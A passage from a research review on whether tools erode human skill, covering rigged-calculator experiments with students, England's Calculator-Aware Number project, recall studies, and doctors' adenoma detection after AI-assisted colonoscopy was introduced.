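| Problem | True answer | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, prize offered) |
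|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Cost per credit hour | 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, shown as −63 | 63 | – | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | 0.45 | – | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, because two of the percentages printed for Study 3 don't match them. The article gives 52.21 percent for the grandmother's age, but 53 of 96 is 55.2 percent. It gives 38.30 percent for the cost per credit hour, but 28 of 94 is 29.8 percent. Someone may have copied that figure from the 0.5 × 0.9 item, for which 38.30 percent is correct, or the count may be the misprint.

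The description of Study 2 contains another slip, giving the grandmother's birth year as 1945 and her false age as 114. A woman born in 1945 was 49 in 1994, and adding 120 percent gives 108. An age of 114 fits a birth year of 1942, which the article uses in Study 1 and in its closing discussion.

Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) repeated the wrong year and reported that 47 percent of respondents showed no suspicion when told the woman was 114. Based on the counts, the share was 39 percent in Study 2 and 45 percent in Study 3. Many of these students had not read about a woman, because half of each group saw only a subtraction problem, for which 114 is wrong but not absurd.

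In Study 2, 94 of the 110 students who used the calculator to find the cost per credit hour still let through an answer more than twice the correct one. The wrong answer would have been about $1,240. A rough estimate would have exposed the error, because 12 credit hours at $1,000 each come to $12,000, far more than the $6,766 in the question. In all three studies, students reacted less often to the wrong answer on this problem than to the one on the grandmother's age. LaCour and colleagues attribute the difference to the problem's difficulty. If they are right, people check least well on the problems for which they most need the calculator.

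Students who reacted when the calculator gave a false age for the grandmother were about as likely as the others to use it on the problems that followed.

### What made people more likely to notice

Students with higher numeracy scores reacted more often in all three studies. LaCour and colleagues measured this in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In Study 1, each additional correct answer on the 28-question numeracy test multiplied the odds of reacting by about 1.2. A student who scored one standard deviation (about 4.5 questions) higher than another had roughly 2.5 times the odds. If the lower-scoring student had a 20 percent chance of reacting, the higher-scoring student would have about a 38 percent chance.

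On the same two problems, the figure for one standard deviation of numeracy was about 1.7 in Study 2 and 3 in Study 3. (Numeracy also predicted reactions to the sign and decimal problems, but one estimate in the Study 3 analysis of those problems has a reported standard error of zero, so the model probably did not fit properly.) This is a correlation, and numerate students may also be more conscientious or more interested in mathematics. But the direction is the same every time, and it makes sense that someone has to understand a calculation to see that its result is wrong.

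In Studies 2 and 3, students who read about a grandmother or a tuition bill were also more likely to react than students who saw only numbers. The researchers assigned the wording at random in these studies, so the difference is good evidence that concrete wording caused more students to react. In Study 2, concrete wording multiplied the odds of reacting by about 8, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 24. The Study 3 estimate is over 100, but its interval runs from about 20 to 600, so it is too imprecise to take literally.

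In Study 1, concrete wording made no clear difference. A grandmother aged 60 is as believable as one aged 52, so the story gave students no reason to doubt the answer. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found that raising the error from 15 to 120 percent had no detectable effect on students who saw only numbers, but it did have an effect when students could compare the answer with something they knew about the world. According to Craghead, Reys and colleagues found something similar in 1980, when students estimated better on problems with a context than on pure computation.

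This result probably applies to other kinds of checking. The payroll engineer is more likely to notice a wrong total if she asks what one employee would take home than if she only checks whether the formula looks right. Her knowledge of the subject can only help, though, if the error produces a strange result, just as the story of the grandmother did not help students who saw 60.

Making students wait for the calculator's answer did not clearly help. In Study 1, half of them saw each answer only after four seconds, a delay LaCour and colleagues hoped would prompt a rough mental calculation. The estimated effect was slightly negative, but the interval runs from about one-sixth to more than double the odds without a delay, so a useful benefit remains possible. The researchers note that people in other experiments relied more on mental arithmetic when a calculator was slow. In one of those experiments,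 participants earned more for working faster, whereas the Louisiana students had no reason to mind the wait.

A delay gives people time to estimate, but the QAMA calculator requires them to, because it shows an answer only after the user has entered a reasonable estimate. ATD (2014), an association for workplace trainers, described the device and quoted its inventor, Ilan Samson, on bringing back "the full involvement of the mind", but gave no evidence that using it makes people better at catching errors.

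Offering a prize did not clearly help either. In Study 3, the researchers promised a $5 gift card to 12 students drawn at random from the top 15 percent. Across the four problems in the table, students reacted to 41 percent of false answers, compared with 37 percent in Study 2. Chance could easily produce this difference, but the data are also consistent with a large benefit.

It was also a weak test of motivation, because the cards were worth only about 50 cents per student on average. The students in Study 3 scored about half a standard deviation higher on numeracy than those in the earlier studies, and LaCour and colleagues took this as a sign that the prize had worked. But they had not randomly assigned students to the prize, so those in Study 3 may already have been better at mathematics. At most, the study shows that a small reward for doing well does not reliably make people check.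 A reward for each error caught might work differently.

### Whether calculators are to blame

LaCour told Times Higher Education that students today have had "less practice calculating simple problems by hand" than earlier generations. This may well explain the results, but the experiments can't test it because all of the students grew up with calculators. The students in Study 1 whose calculators worked properly show how often students retype a problem anyway, but there was no comparison group to show how well people who learned arithmetic without a calculator check its answers.

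Less practice may weaken people's ability to estimate. The good estimators whom Reys and colleagues interviewed were unsure how they had learned to estimate, but suggested that they had taught themselves because they needed to. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* describes how the pocket calculator left adults with fewer and fewer occasions to do long calculations on paper. If people learn to estimate only when they have to, calculators could keep them from learning by removing the need.

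However, estimation was already weak when calculators were still uncommon in American lessons. In a 1984 summary, Craghead cites national tests in which only 24 percent of 13-year-olds picked the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8, which is about 2 because both fractions are close to 1. Only 21 percent picked the right estimate for 3.04 × 5.3. Both results are about what pupils would get by guessing among four options.

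Paper-and-pencil teaching may have been part of the reason. Craghead describes research from the early 1980s in which students did worse at estimating answers to exercises than at working them out exactly. When asked for an estimate, many students calculated the exact answer and then rounded it. They had learned a written procedure so thoroughly that they used it even for a task meant to avoid it. LaCour and colleagues cite a 1982 study of sixth-graders on how rarely students estimate an answer first.

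Jones and Tanner (1998) considered standards of numeracy in Britain poor, but not significantly different from those before calculators, and blamed the way schools taught the subject. Their claim concerns numeracy in general, so it doesn't show whether people became worse at noticing errors.

The evidence that LaCour and colleagues cite for a decline in students' mathematics also doesn't show whether calculators caused it. One of their sources compares psychology undergraduates in 1992 and 2002, and another compares young Canadian adults in 1993 and 2005. Calculators were common throughout both periods. Heavier use could still have caused a decline, but so could other changes in those years.

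They also cite several recent studies as suggesting a negative link between calculator use and skill. In one of these, *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, Boyle and Farreras (2015) randomly assigned 200 college students to work with or without a calculator. Their main result was that students with a calculator did better. We can infer little from this about unaided performance, but it is not evidence of harm.

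To investigate the cause, LaCour and colleagues suggest either giving the rigged calculator to adults of a wide range of ages or following groups of students over several years to see whether they shift more of their mental arithmetic to calculators. Comparing ages would be quicker but harder to interpret, because a 70-year-old who learned arithmetic before calculators also has fifty more years of experience with bills and prices than a 20-year-old. A cleaner test would be to teach some classes with calculators and others without, as in the classroom experiments, and then give both groups the rigged one.

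The experiments show that a person can have the skill to spot an error and still accept it. The good estimators in 1980 are the clearest case. The undergraduates are harder to classify because LaCour and colleagues never asked them to solve the same problems without a calculator. Almost any university student can subtract 1942 from 1994, so those who accepted 114 probably either trusted the display or weren't paying attention. Those who accepted 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9 may not have understood decimals well enough to see the error.

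### When trusting the calculator is reasonable

The students' trust in the calculator was reasonable. According to an article in The Conversation about the experiments, people have no reason to be suspicious of a calculator, nothing bad happened to the students who were fooled, and nobody has the time and energy to question every tool. The students might have been more careful with a tax return, where a mistake could have consequences.

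Suppose that a person's mental calculations are wrong one time in 20 and a calculator's display is wrong one time in 200, mostly through typing mistakes. When the two disagree and only one is wrong, the calculator is right about 91 percent of the time. On these assumptions, a good estimator who sees a modest disagreement is usually right to doubt the estimate.

When the disagreement is large, the same reasoning instead favors the person's judgment. A person may well be wrong about whether a grandmother is 52 or 60, but is very unlikely to be wrong that someone born in 1942 was under 100 in 1994. If the chance of such a mistake is one in 10,000, the display is almost certainly wrong. The calculator's usual reliability therefore doesn't justify accepting 114, at least for students who knew that the number was an age.

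Whether a calculator's answer is worth checking depends on how serious an error would be. If one answer in 200 is wrong and a quick estimate takes five seconds, a person spends about 17 minutes estimating for each error that occurs. That is too long for a quiz that earns course credit whatever the score, but very little for a payroll. Someone whose job is to check can't justify skipping the check by saying the tool is reliable, because the employer is paying for a check that doesn't depend on the tool.

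The defence also assumes that a calculator is easy to use correctly. In *Calculators are needlessly bad*, Thimbleby (2000) reviewed a model then considered state of the art and found its design confusing and essentially non-mathematical. Even calculators that work as intended can give different answers to the same keystrokes. For 2 + 3 × 4, many basic ones add first and show 20, while scientific ones multiply first and show 14.

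People can also enter the wrong problem into a working calculator. LaCour and colleagues left the calculator accurate for one question, which asked students to simplify −5.25². By convention, the square is applied before the minus sign, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in Study 2, and 9 of 122 in Study 3. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25 and submitted a positive number because they believed the minus signs would cancel. The calculator had multiplied correctly, so whether students trusted it would have made no difference.

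Typing mistakes are more common in ordinary life than rigged calculators, and they can be harder to spot. If someone swaps two digits of the grandmother's birth year and enters 1994 − 1924 instead of 1994 − 1942, a working calculator shows 70. That is a believable age for a grandmother, so the person will catch the mistake only if they have already estimated that the answer should be about 50.

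## Teaching that kept arithmetic skill alongside calculators

Most of the classroom experiments added calculators to ordinary lessons in written arithmetic. One British project instead dropped much of the written arithmetic and taught mental arithmetic with the calculator.

### The Calculator-Aware Number project

Hilary Shuard of Homerton College, Cambridge, led the Calculator-Aware Number project (CAN), which ran in primary schools in England and Wales from 1986 to 1989. A continuation project lasted until 1992. According to the Mathematics Centre's *Calculating Changes Background*, which quotes extensively from the project's report, CAN began with about 20 classes of six-year-olds in some 15 schools and grew to include thousands of children.

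Every child always had a calculator and decided when to use it. Teachers stopped teaching the standard column methods for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing on paper. Children did what they could in their heads and used the calculator for the rest. Teachers encouraged them to find their own mental methods and explain them to each other.

*Towards a Calculator-Aware Number Curriculum* (Ruthven, 2009) describes how calculators can support mental arithmetic. For example, children who add 10 to a number by counting up in ones might first use a calculator to add 10 to several numbers and look for a pattern. They then predict each answer before the calculator shows it. Finally, they try to answer faster than someone using the calculator.

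CAN pupils also solved problems by guessing and testing. One child wanted to know what to subtract from 67 to get 18, guessed 40, got 27 on the calculator and then tried a higher number. Each time, the child had to judge whether the result was too high or too low, which is good practice for checking answers.

Pupils can also use a calculator to check an answer with a different calculation, for example by dividing a product by one of the numbers they multiplied. This is better than retyping the problem. When LaCour and colleagues rigged a calculator to give wrong answers, students who retyped a problem got the same wrong answer again.

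Critics doubted that children learned much this way. Bierhoff (1996), whom Ruthven quotes, objected that pupils who use a calculator to explore a pattern such as 91, 81, 71 contribute hardly more than if the teacher had dictated the numbers. Ruthven replied that a pupil can continue this pattern on paper just by looking at the digits, but must recognise it as repeated subtraction of 10 to produce it on a calculator. Ruthven's reply is a good one for this task, but it depends on the teacher designing the task so that pupils have to think.

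The project ended as the government introduced a national curriculum, soon followed by national tests. Schools that had taken part brought back standard written methods and sometimes restricted calculators. Their teachers told researchers they had tried to keep the project's principles, but had found it hard to plan children's progress from one lesson or year to the next without a conventional scheme of work.

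### Ruthven's follow-up

The first comparisons favoured CAN. In one group of schools, the first year's intake did better in mathematics than pupils elsewhere, and so did the second year's, by a smaller margin. But the tests did not cover standard written methods, and the project team warned that it could not make conditions equal in the two sets of schools.

Ruthven and two colleagues followed children who started school after CAN and its extra support had ended. They compared schools that had taken part with matched schools that had not. At age seven, pupils in the former project schools were more likely to have high marks in mathematics, but also more likely to have low ones. Teachers' comments suggested that open-ended work had stretched successful pupils and given struggling ones too little structure. By age 11, the two groups did not differ substantially in national tests or in the researchers'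 own tests of number concepts.

The two groups did differ in how they calculated. Ruthven (1998) analysed how 29 pupils from former project schools and 27 from comparison schools tackled a set of number problems near the end of primary school. In the former project schools, 38 percent of pupils solved every problem mentally, compared with 19 percent in the comparison schools, and 24 percent used written methods or a calculator more than once, compared with 52 percent.

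One problem was to find the cost of five 19p stamps. The table shows how many pupils used each method to solve it. One pupil in each group used more than one method.

| Method | Former project schools (29 pupils) | Comparison schools (27 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental, by splitting 19 or rounding it to 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Other mental methods | 3 | 5 |
| Written multiplication in columns | 1 | 7 |
| Written addition in columns | 3 | 1 |
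| Calculator | 7 | 9 |

The first row lists the most efficient methods. For example, one pupil worked out that five twenties make a pound and took away 5p. In the former project schools, 55 percent of pupils used such a method, compared with 22 percent in the comparison schools.

With so few pupils, these differences are imprecise. The 19-percentage-point gap in solving everything mentally has a 95 percent interval from about −4 to 42, so it could be due to chance. The interval for using written methods or a calculator more than once runs from about 3 to 52 points, and the one for efficient methods on the stamps problem from about 9 to 57. All three intervals are probably too narrow because they don't account for pupils in the same school sharing teachers.

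Hodgen and colleagues say the former project pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. That goes further than Ruthven's own account, in which the groups did equally well on tests of number concepts at age 11. The follow-up gives stronger evidence that the pupils preferred mental methods, and used more efficient ones, than that they were better at arithmetic overall.

### Why pupils with free access calculated mentally

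Children who always had a calculator at hand used it less, and Ruthven's explanation is that they had good alternatives. Their teachers had encouraged informal mental methods from an early age, explicitly taught them to break numbers into parts, and expected them to use calculators responsibly. In the comparison schools, teachers mainly taught approved written methods. Pupils there practised mental arithmetic mostly through rapid questioning, which taught them to answer quickly or give up, and they had little experience of deciding for themselves when to use a calculator.

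For easy problems, mental methods can also be quicker. In *Why Do The Math?*, Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008) had undergraduates practise made-up arithmetic with letters. After about 30 repetitions of each problem, the students answered faster in their heads than with a calculator that needed only two key presses. A child who knows how to turn 5 × 19 into 100 − 5 may likewise see no reason to use a calculator.

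Attitudes to calculators probably matter too. Price (1997) noted that some teachers, parents and children regard using calculators as cheating, and suggested that children who believe this might choose a different method when a teacher is present. A child who chooses a method by what the teacher allows does not learn which method suits the problem.

The explanation is plausible, but Ruthven did not test its parts separately. The evidence that these pupils used calculators less is also weaker than it first appears, because the general figures combine calculators with written methods. On the stamps problem, 7 of 29 pupils in the former project schools used a calculator, compared with 9 of 27 in the comparison schools, a difference that chance could easily produce. The bigger change was that pupils in the former project schools had largely replaced written multiplication with mental arithmetic.

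### Misreading a correct answer

Ruthven's follow-up also included a harder problem. Pupils had to say how many 42-seat coaches 313 people would need for a trip and how many places would be left over. About 60 percent used a calculator at some point.

Most of the pupils who used a calculator divided 313 by 42 and got 7.452380952. One girl, whom Ruthven calls Karen, assumed she had made a typing mistake, entered the problem again and then tried 42 ÷ 313. A boy called Damon said that about seven coaches were needed, and took the 4 after the decimal point to mean four spare places. Other pupils multiplied 42 by 7 to get 294, saw that this was 19 short of 313, and typically answered that there would be seven coaches with 19 places left. Those 19 people would actually have no seats, so the group needs eight coaches, which leaves 23 places empty.

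One girl, Joanne, solved the coach problem by trying 12, 10 and then 8 coaches on the calculator. Ruthven suggests that leaving all the multiplication to the calculator freed her attention for judging the results. Guessing and testing can also correct mistakes. Another girl misread 62.6 passengers per coach as 52, but the mistake didn't matter because she still saw that this was too many and tried more coaches.

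The calculator made no errors here, so distrusting it would not have prevented the pupils' wrong answers. They needed to know what a decimal remainder means. Ruthven says these pupils had little training in using calculators, partly because national tests sometimes barred their use.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Schools were not randomly assigned to CAN. Foxman and Duffin, in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, note that research projects take place in schools that agree to join and that get support and guidance other schools don't. These schools may have had unusually keen mathematics teachers. The follow-up used matched schools, but matching can't fully account for enthusiasm. Teachers who had spent years discussing mental methods with colleagues may also have continued to teach those methods skilfully once the project ended.

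A similar project in Australia ran from 1990 to 1994 and included control groups without calculators. Foxman and Duffin say it produced very similar results, which makes it less likely that CAN's results came only from unusual schools. But Duffin had evaluated CAN and so was not a disinterested judge.

The follow-up also tested a weakened version of the project, because the schools had brought back standard written methods and the children Ruthven studied had learned at least some of them. We therefore can't tell how children would have done at 11 if they had never learned those methods. CAN's original pupils probably never became fluent in column arithmetic, making it an unformed skill in this report's terms. The project's organisers accepted that because they thought adults no longer needed column arithmetic.

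Nobody tested CAN pupils with calculators rigged to give wrong answers, so the results don't show whether their mental arithmetic made them more likely to question such answers.

### Whether the basics must come first

Many people think children should learn arithmetic thoroughly before they use a calculator. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) argues that calculators were safe partly because pupils learned the basic skills first, and advises students to "construct before you delegate".

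Marilyn Suydam concluded in a 1979 review, summarised by Foxman and Duffin, that calculators did not harm written calculation provided pupils had learned the basics first. Vanderbilt University (2008) reported an experiment in which third-graders (aged about eight or nine) spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves and others read them from a calculator, and then they all took a test. Using the calculator made no difference to children who already knew some multiplication facts, but children who were weak at multiplication did worse after using it.

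That seems to conflict with Ellington's finding that low-ability pupils did better on paper after learning with calculators. But most of Ellington's pupils were older and would have first learned multiplication years before. A low-ability 15-year-old may know more multiplication facts than an average eight-year-old. The Vanderbilt experiment was also very short, so it shows only the effect of using a calculator in place of a single practice session.

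CAN is evidence against a strict version of the rule. Its pupils had calculators from the age of six, before they knew much arithmetic, and a follow-up of later pupils at the same schools found no sign of lasting harm. Foxman and Duffin conclude that there are two proven ways to teach number skills: develop mental arithmetic before allowing calculators, or develop the two together. "Proven" is too strong for the second, given how the schools were selected. Osano leaves open whether the need to build skills first is a fixed limit or a result of how schools have taught mathematics. Still, CAN suggests that, at least in arithmetic, it is partly a result of teaching.

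In both approaches, pupils practise mental arithmetic. Jones and Tanner found a similar link between teaching and skill when they tested more than 1,500 British pupils, aged about 12, without calculators. On whole numbers and decimals, the pupils did about as well as those in earlier studies, but they did worse on fractions, which schools no longer taught extensively at that age.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) makes the stronger claim that calculators do no harm "precisely when" teachers deliberately maintain pupils' number sense. This is a sensible reading of the research, but the experiments can't establish it because ordinary teaching continued in most of them.

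England's 2013 national curriculum adopted a version of the basics-first rule. Boorman, in *Should Primary School Children Be 'Calculator Aware' or 'Calculator Beware'?*, quotes its instruction that calculators should not be a substitute for good written and mental arithmetic. The curriculum delays calculators until near the end of primary school, almost the opposite of what CAN did.

### Trying to remember before using the calculator

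Pupils who have a calculator can still practise recalling answers if they try to remember each one before pressing keys. In a 2008 experiment, Pyke and colleagues tested what happens when people don't have to try to remember first. They taught 32 undergraduates problems such as A + 4 = E, where the answer is the letter four places after A. None of the students had practised these before, which avoids the difficulty of testing adults on sums they already know.

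Each student practised one set of six problems with a calculator and another set without it, 36 times per problem. They always saw the full answer afterwards. In a test without a calculator, they got 90.5 percent right after practising without one and 86.4 percent after practising with one. These figures include new problems, on which the type of practice made no clear difference. Students were 10 percent more accurate on practised problems than on new ones if they had practised without a calculator, but no more accurate if they had practised with one.

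The students didn't realise this. They estimated that they had memorised 3.9 of the six problems when they practised with the calculator and 3.3 without it. Someone who sees a correct answer many times can easily mistake recognising it for being able to produce it.

Pyke and LeFevre were more hopeful in their 2011 article, *Calculator use need not undermine direct-access ability*. "Direct access" means recalling an answer from memory without working it out. Any harm to recall probably comes from skipping the attempt to remember, which a calculator makes easy but does not require.

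A later experiment by Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018), *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, supports that explanation. Participants answered new problems from memory if they could. Otherwise, depending on the condition, they worked out the answer mentally, used a normal calculator or used one with scrambled keys. They remembered the most after using the scrambled calculator, which the researchers attribute to people trying harder to remember when the alternative was a nuisance. Participants also rarely recalled an answer once they had started calculating, which suggests that people need to try to remember before they calculate.

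The scrambled keys may also have helped by making people spend longer on each problem. These experiments measured memory for a few facts, and in the 2008 study the tests often came within the same 90-minute session. The experiments provide good evidence that trying to recall an answer helps people remember it, but no direct evidence that it helps them notice a wrong answer.

### Lessons designed around calculators

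Ellington also looked at studies in which teachers used materials designed for use with calculators. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The calculator analogy* that pupils in these studies improved substantially more than pupils in other studies. They conclude that pupils benefit most when teachers use calculators for exploring ideas rather than for drill or checking answers.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because these studies were a small part of Ellington's collection and compared pupils who had both calculators and special lessons with pupils who had neither. The special lessons might have worked just as well without calculators. In most of the other studies, both groups had the same lessons apart from the calculator, so the difference between the two sets of results can't show how much the calculator contributed. CAN has the same problem because it changed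 the teaching, the curriculum and the tool at once.

### Age and frequency of use

Hodgen and colleagues describe two larger sources of data on when pupils should use calculators. The first is TIMSS 2007, an international test of mathematics and science. Pupils aged nine or ten scored significantly lower on average in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. Among pupils aged 13 or 14, countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those with a ban.

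This and the negative result for American Grade 4 pupils fit the idea that calculators do more harm while pupils are still learning basic arithmetic. But countries differ in many other ways, including teaching, homework and how much parents spend on tutors. Foxman and Duffin note that in a 1991 international study, Korea and Switzerland, which introduced calculators late, did well, but so did France and the Soviet Union, which had not banned them. England's number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were generally available in its schools.

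A country's current policy can also be misleading. In the 1995 TIMSS, some of the highest-scoring countries reported heavy calculator use among 13- and 14-year-olds, but pupils in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong had learned arithmetic without calculators and were introduced to them only at that age.

The other source is the Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme, which followed English primary pupils for five years. Pupils did worse, on average, if their teachers allowed calculators either rarely or on most days. Teachers might have given calculators more often to classes that were already struggling, which would make frequent use look harmful. Teachers who rarely allowed calculators might have differed in other ways, such as being less confident in mathematics.

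The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day. This is reasonable, cautious advice, but CAN pupils had access every day and many came to prefer mental arithmetic. Whether pupils still do some calculating themselves probably matters more than how often a calculator is available.

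### Protective conditions, ranked by evidence

1. Building a foundation first has moderate support, from the Vanderbilt experiment, Suydam's review and the pattern by age in TIMSS. The main evidence against making it a strict rule is CAN, where pupils developed mental arithmetic and calculator use together.

2. Attempting an answer before using the tool has moderate but narrow support. The experiments by Pyke and colleagues controlled the practice carefully, but tested adults' memory for made-up arithmetic. Forcing a pause is not enough by itself, since LaCour and colleagues found no clear benefit from making students wait for the calculator's answer.

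3. Teaching people to choose a method has limited support. Pupils in CAN's former schools had practice in making this choice and used more efficient mental methods, but Ruthven interviewed only 56 pupils in total, and their schools also taught mental arithmetic differently.

4. Testing without the tool has strong support as a way to find out what people can do, because students in the 2008 experiment overestimated what they had memorised with a calculator. The evidence that such tests protect skills is weak and indirect. National tests did lead former CAN schools to bring back written methods, so tests can change what people practise, but none of these studies compared pupils who expected a test without calculators with pupils who did not.

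5. Teaching estimation has the weakest direct support, although it is the condition most closely related to checking. Hodgen and colleagues recommend teaching pupils to estimate and predict so that they can check a calculator's display. Older tools required some of this. A slide rule shows the digits of an answer but not where the decimal point goes, so its users had to work out the rough size themselves. Calculators removed that requirement, and none of these studies tested whether lessons in estimation make people better at catching a calculator's errors. The good estimators who accepted false answers in 1980 suggest that such lessons would also have to teach people when to trust their own estimates.

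## Doctors' unaided detection after AI entered colonoscopy

The calculator studies provide little evidence about competent adults who hand over part of their work. Colonoscopy is closer to that situation, because the doctors had spent decades finding growths by eye before an AI began to point them out.

### What the doctor and the AI each do

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss about 26 percent of adenomas in a single examination (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). They miss a growth either because the camera never shows it or because they don't recognise it on the screen.

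The AI helps only with polyps (growths) that appear on the screen. It analyses the video live and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not.

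These percentages are adenoma detection rates (ADRs). An ADR is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals track it because patients of doctors with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Despite its name, it is not a detection rate in the sense used for seeded errors, since nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

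ADR = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

Suppose a doctor finds an adenoma in 80 percent of the patients who have one. If 35 percent of patients have one, the ADR is 28 percent. If only 28 percent of the next group have one, the ADR drops to 22.4 percent, although the doctor is just as good at finding them.

### The fall in four Polish centres

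Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before AI was introduced with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction because doctors were still getting used to the system.

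The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

After adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. From a starting rate of 28.4 percent, that is a fall to about 21.5 percent, slightly larger than the unadjusted decline.

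The decline varied a lot between centres. The after-AI figures in this table are each centre's total minus the published "before" counts.

| Centre | ADR before AI | ADR without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
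| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it doesn't easily explain why the average rate fell.

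The five female doctors also account for about two-thirds of the decline in detections, though they performed only about a quarter of the colonoscopies. Their ADR fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the 14 male doctors went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more, and with only five women the difference may not be reliable.

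### Whether the patients or the work changed

Budzyń and colleagues compared different patients from two periods. The later group included more men (45.4 percent, up from 38.0), which should have raised the adenoma detection rate, as the researchers point out. But it was also slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should have lowered the rate. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it would miss a shift from 75-year-olds to 65-year-olds. For more than a third of patients in both periods, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown.

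Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the free capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients, and adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms may not capture the difference.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised the possibility that the doctors were overworked. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, and busier doctors may be more tired or hurried. However, these counts cover only diagnostic examinations, and the doctors' total workload may have risen much less because screening examinations had stopped.

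The study did not report withdrawal time, which is the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points this out, and Budzyń and colleagues list it among their limitations. If withdrawal times had stayed the same, hurry would be an unlikely explanation for the drop in detection, but if they had shortened, we still wouldn't know whether the doctors were busier or had become less careful because of the AI.

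### Outcomes that did not clearly fall

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that the study's secondary outcomes are hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant. The average for advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, stayed at about 0.06.

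This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20 percent, nearly the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate (ADR), and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to have detected a 20 percent fall in them.

A different secondary result gives more reason for doubt. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before AI and 1.92 after. If doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, they should have found fewer in these patients too. If instead fewer patients had any adenomas, the average among those who did could easily have stayed the same. But the interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.34, so this is only weak evidence.

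### How the researchers replied

Budzyń and colleagues first told The Hospitalist that a decline in several centres and among most doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". Later in 2025, replying to letters in the journal, they more cautiously called the study hypothesis-generating and said the field needed trials to determine whether the effect was real.

In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors had reallocated their skills. When an AI detects polyps, doctors might look for them less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole lining or judging what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

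In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. They worried that doctors were looking for the AI's boxes instead of for polyps, and that detection of flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, which the ADR doesn't count, might decline more. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that this was possible but untested.

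They also suggested that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the group working without AI in a trial will detect less than it otherwise would have. A large study of American veterans' hospitals, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, largely avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals did not receive the devices. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 that did not, so at least some of the benefit seems to be real. The study did not test how well doctors who had used AI performed without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, described deskilling as an open question.

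### The Norwegian trial

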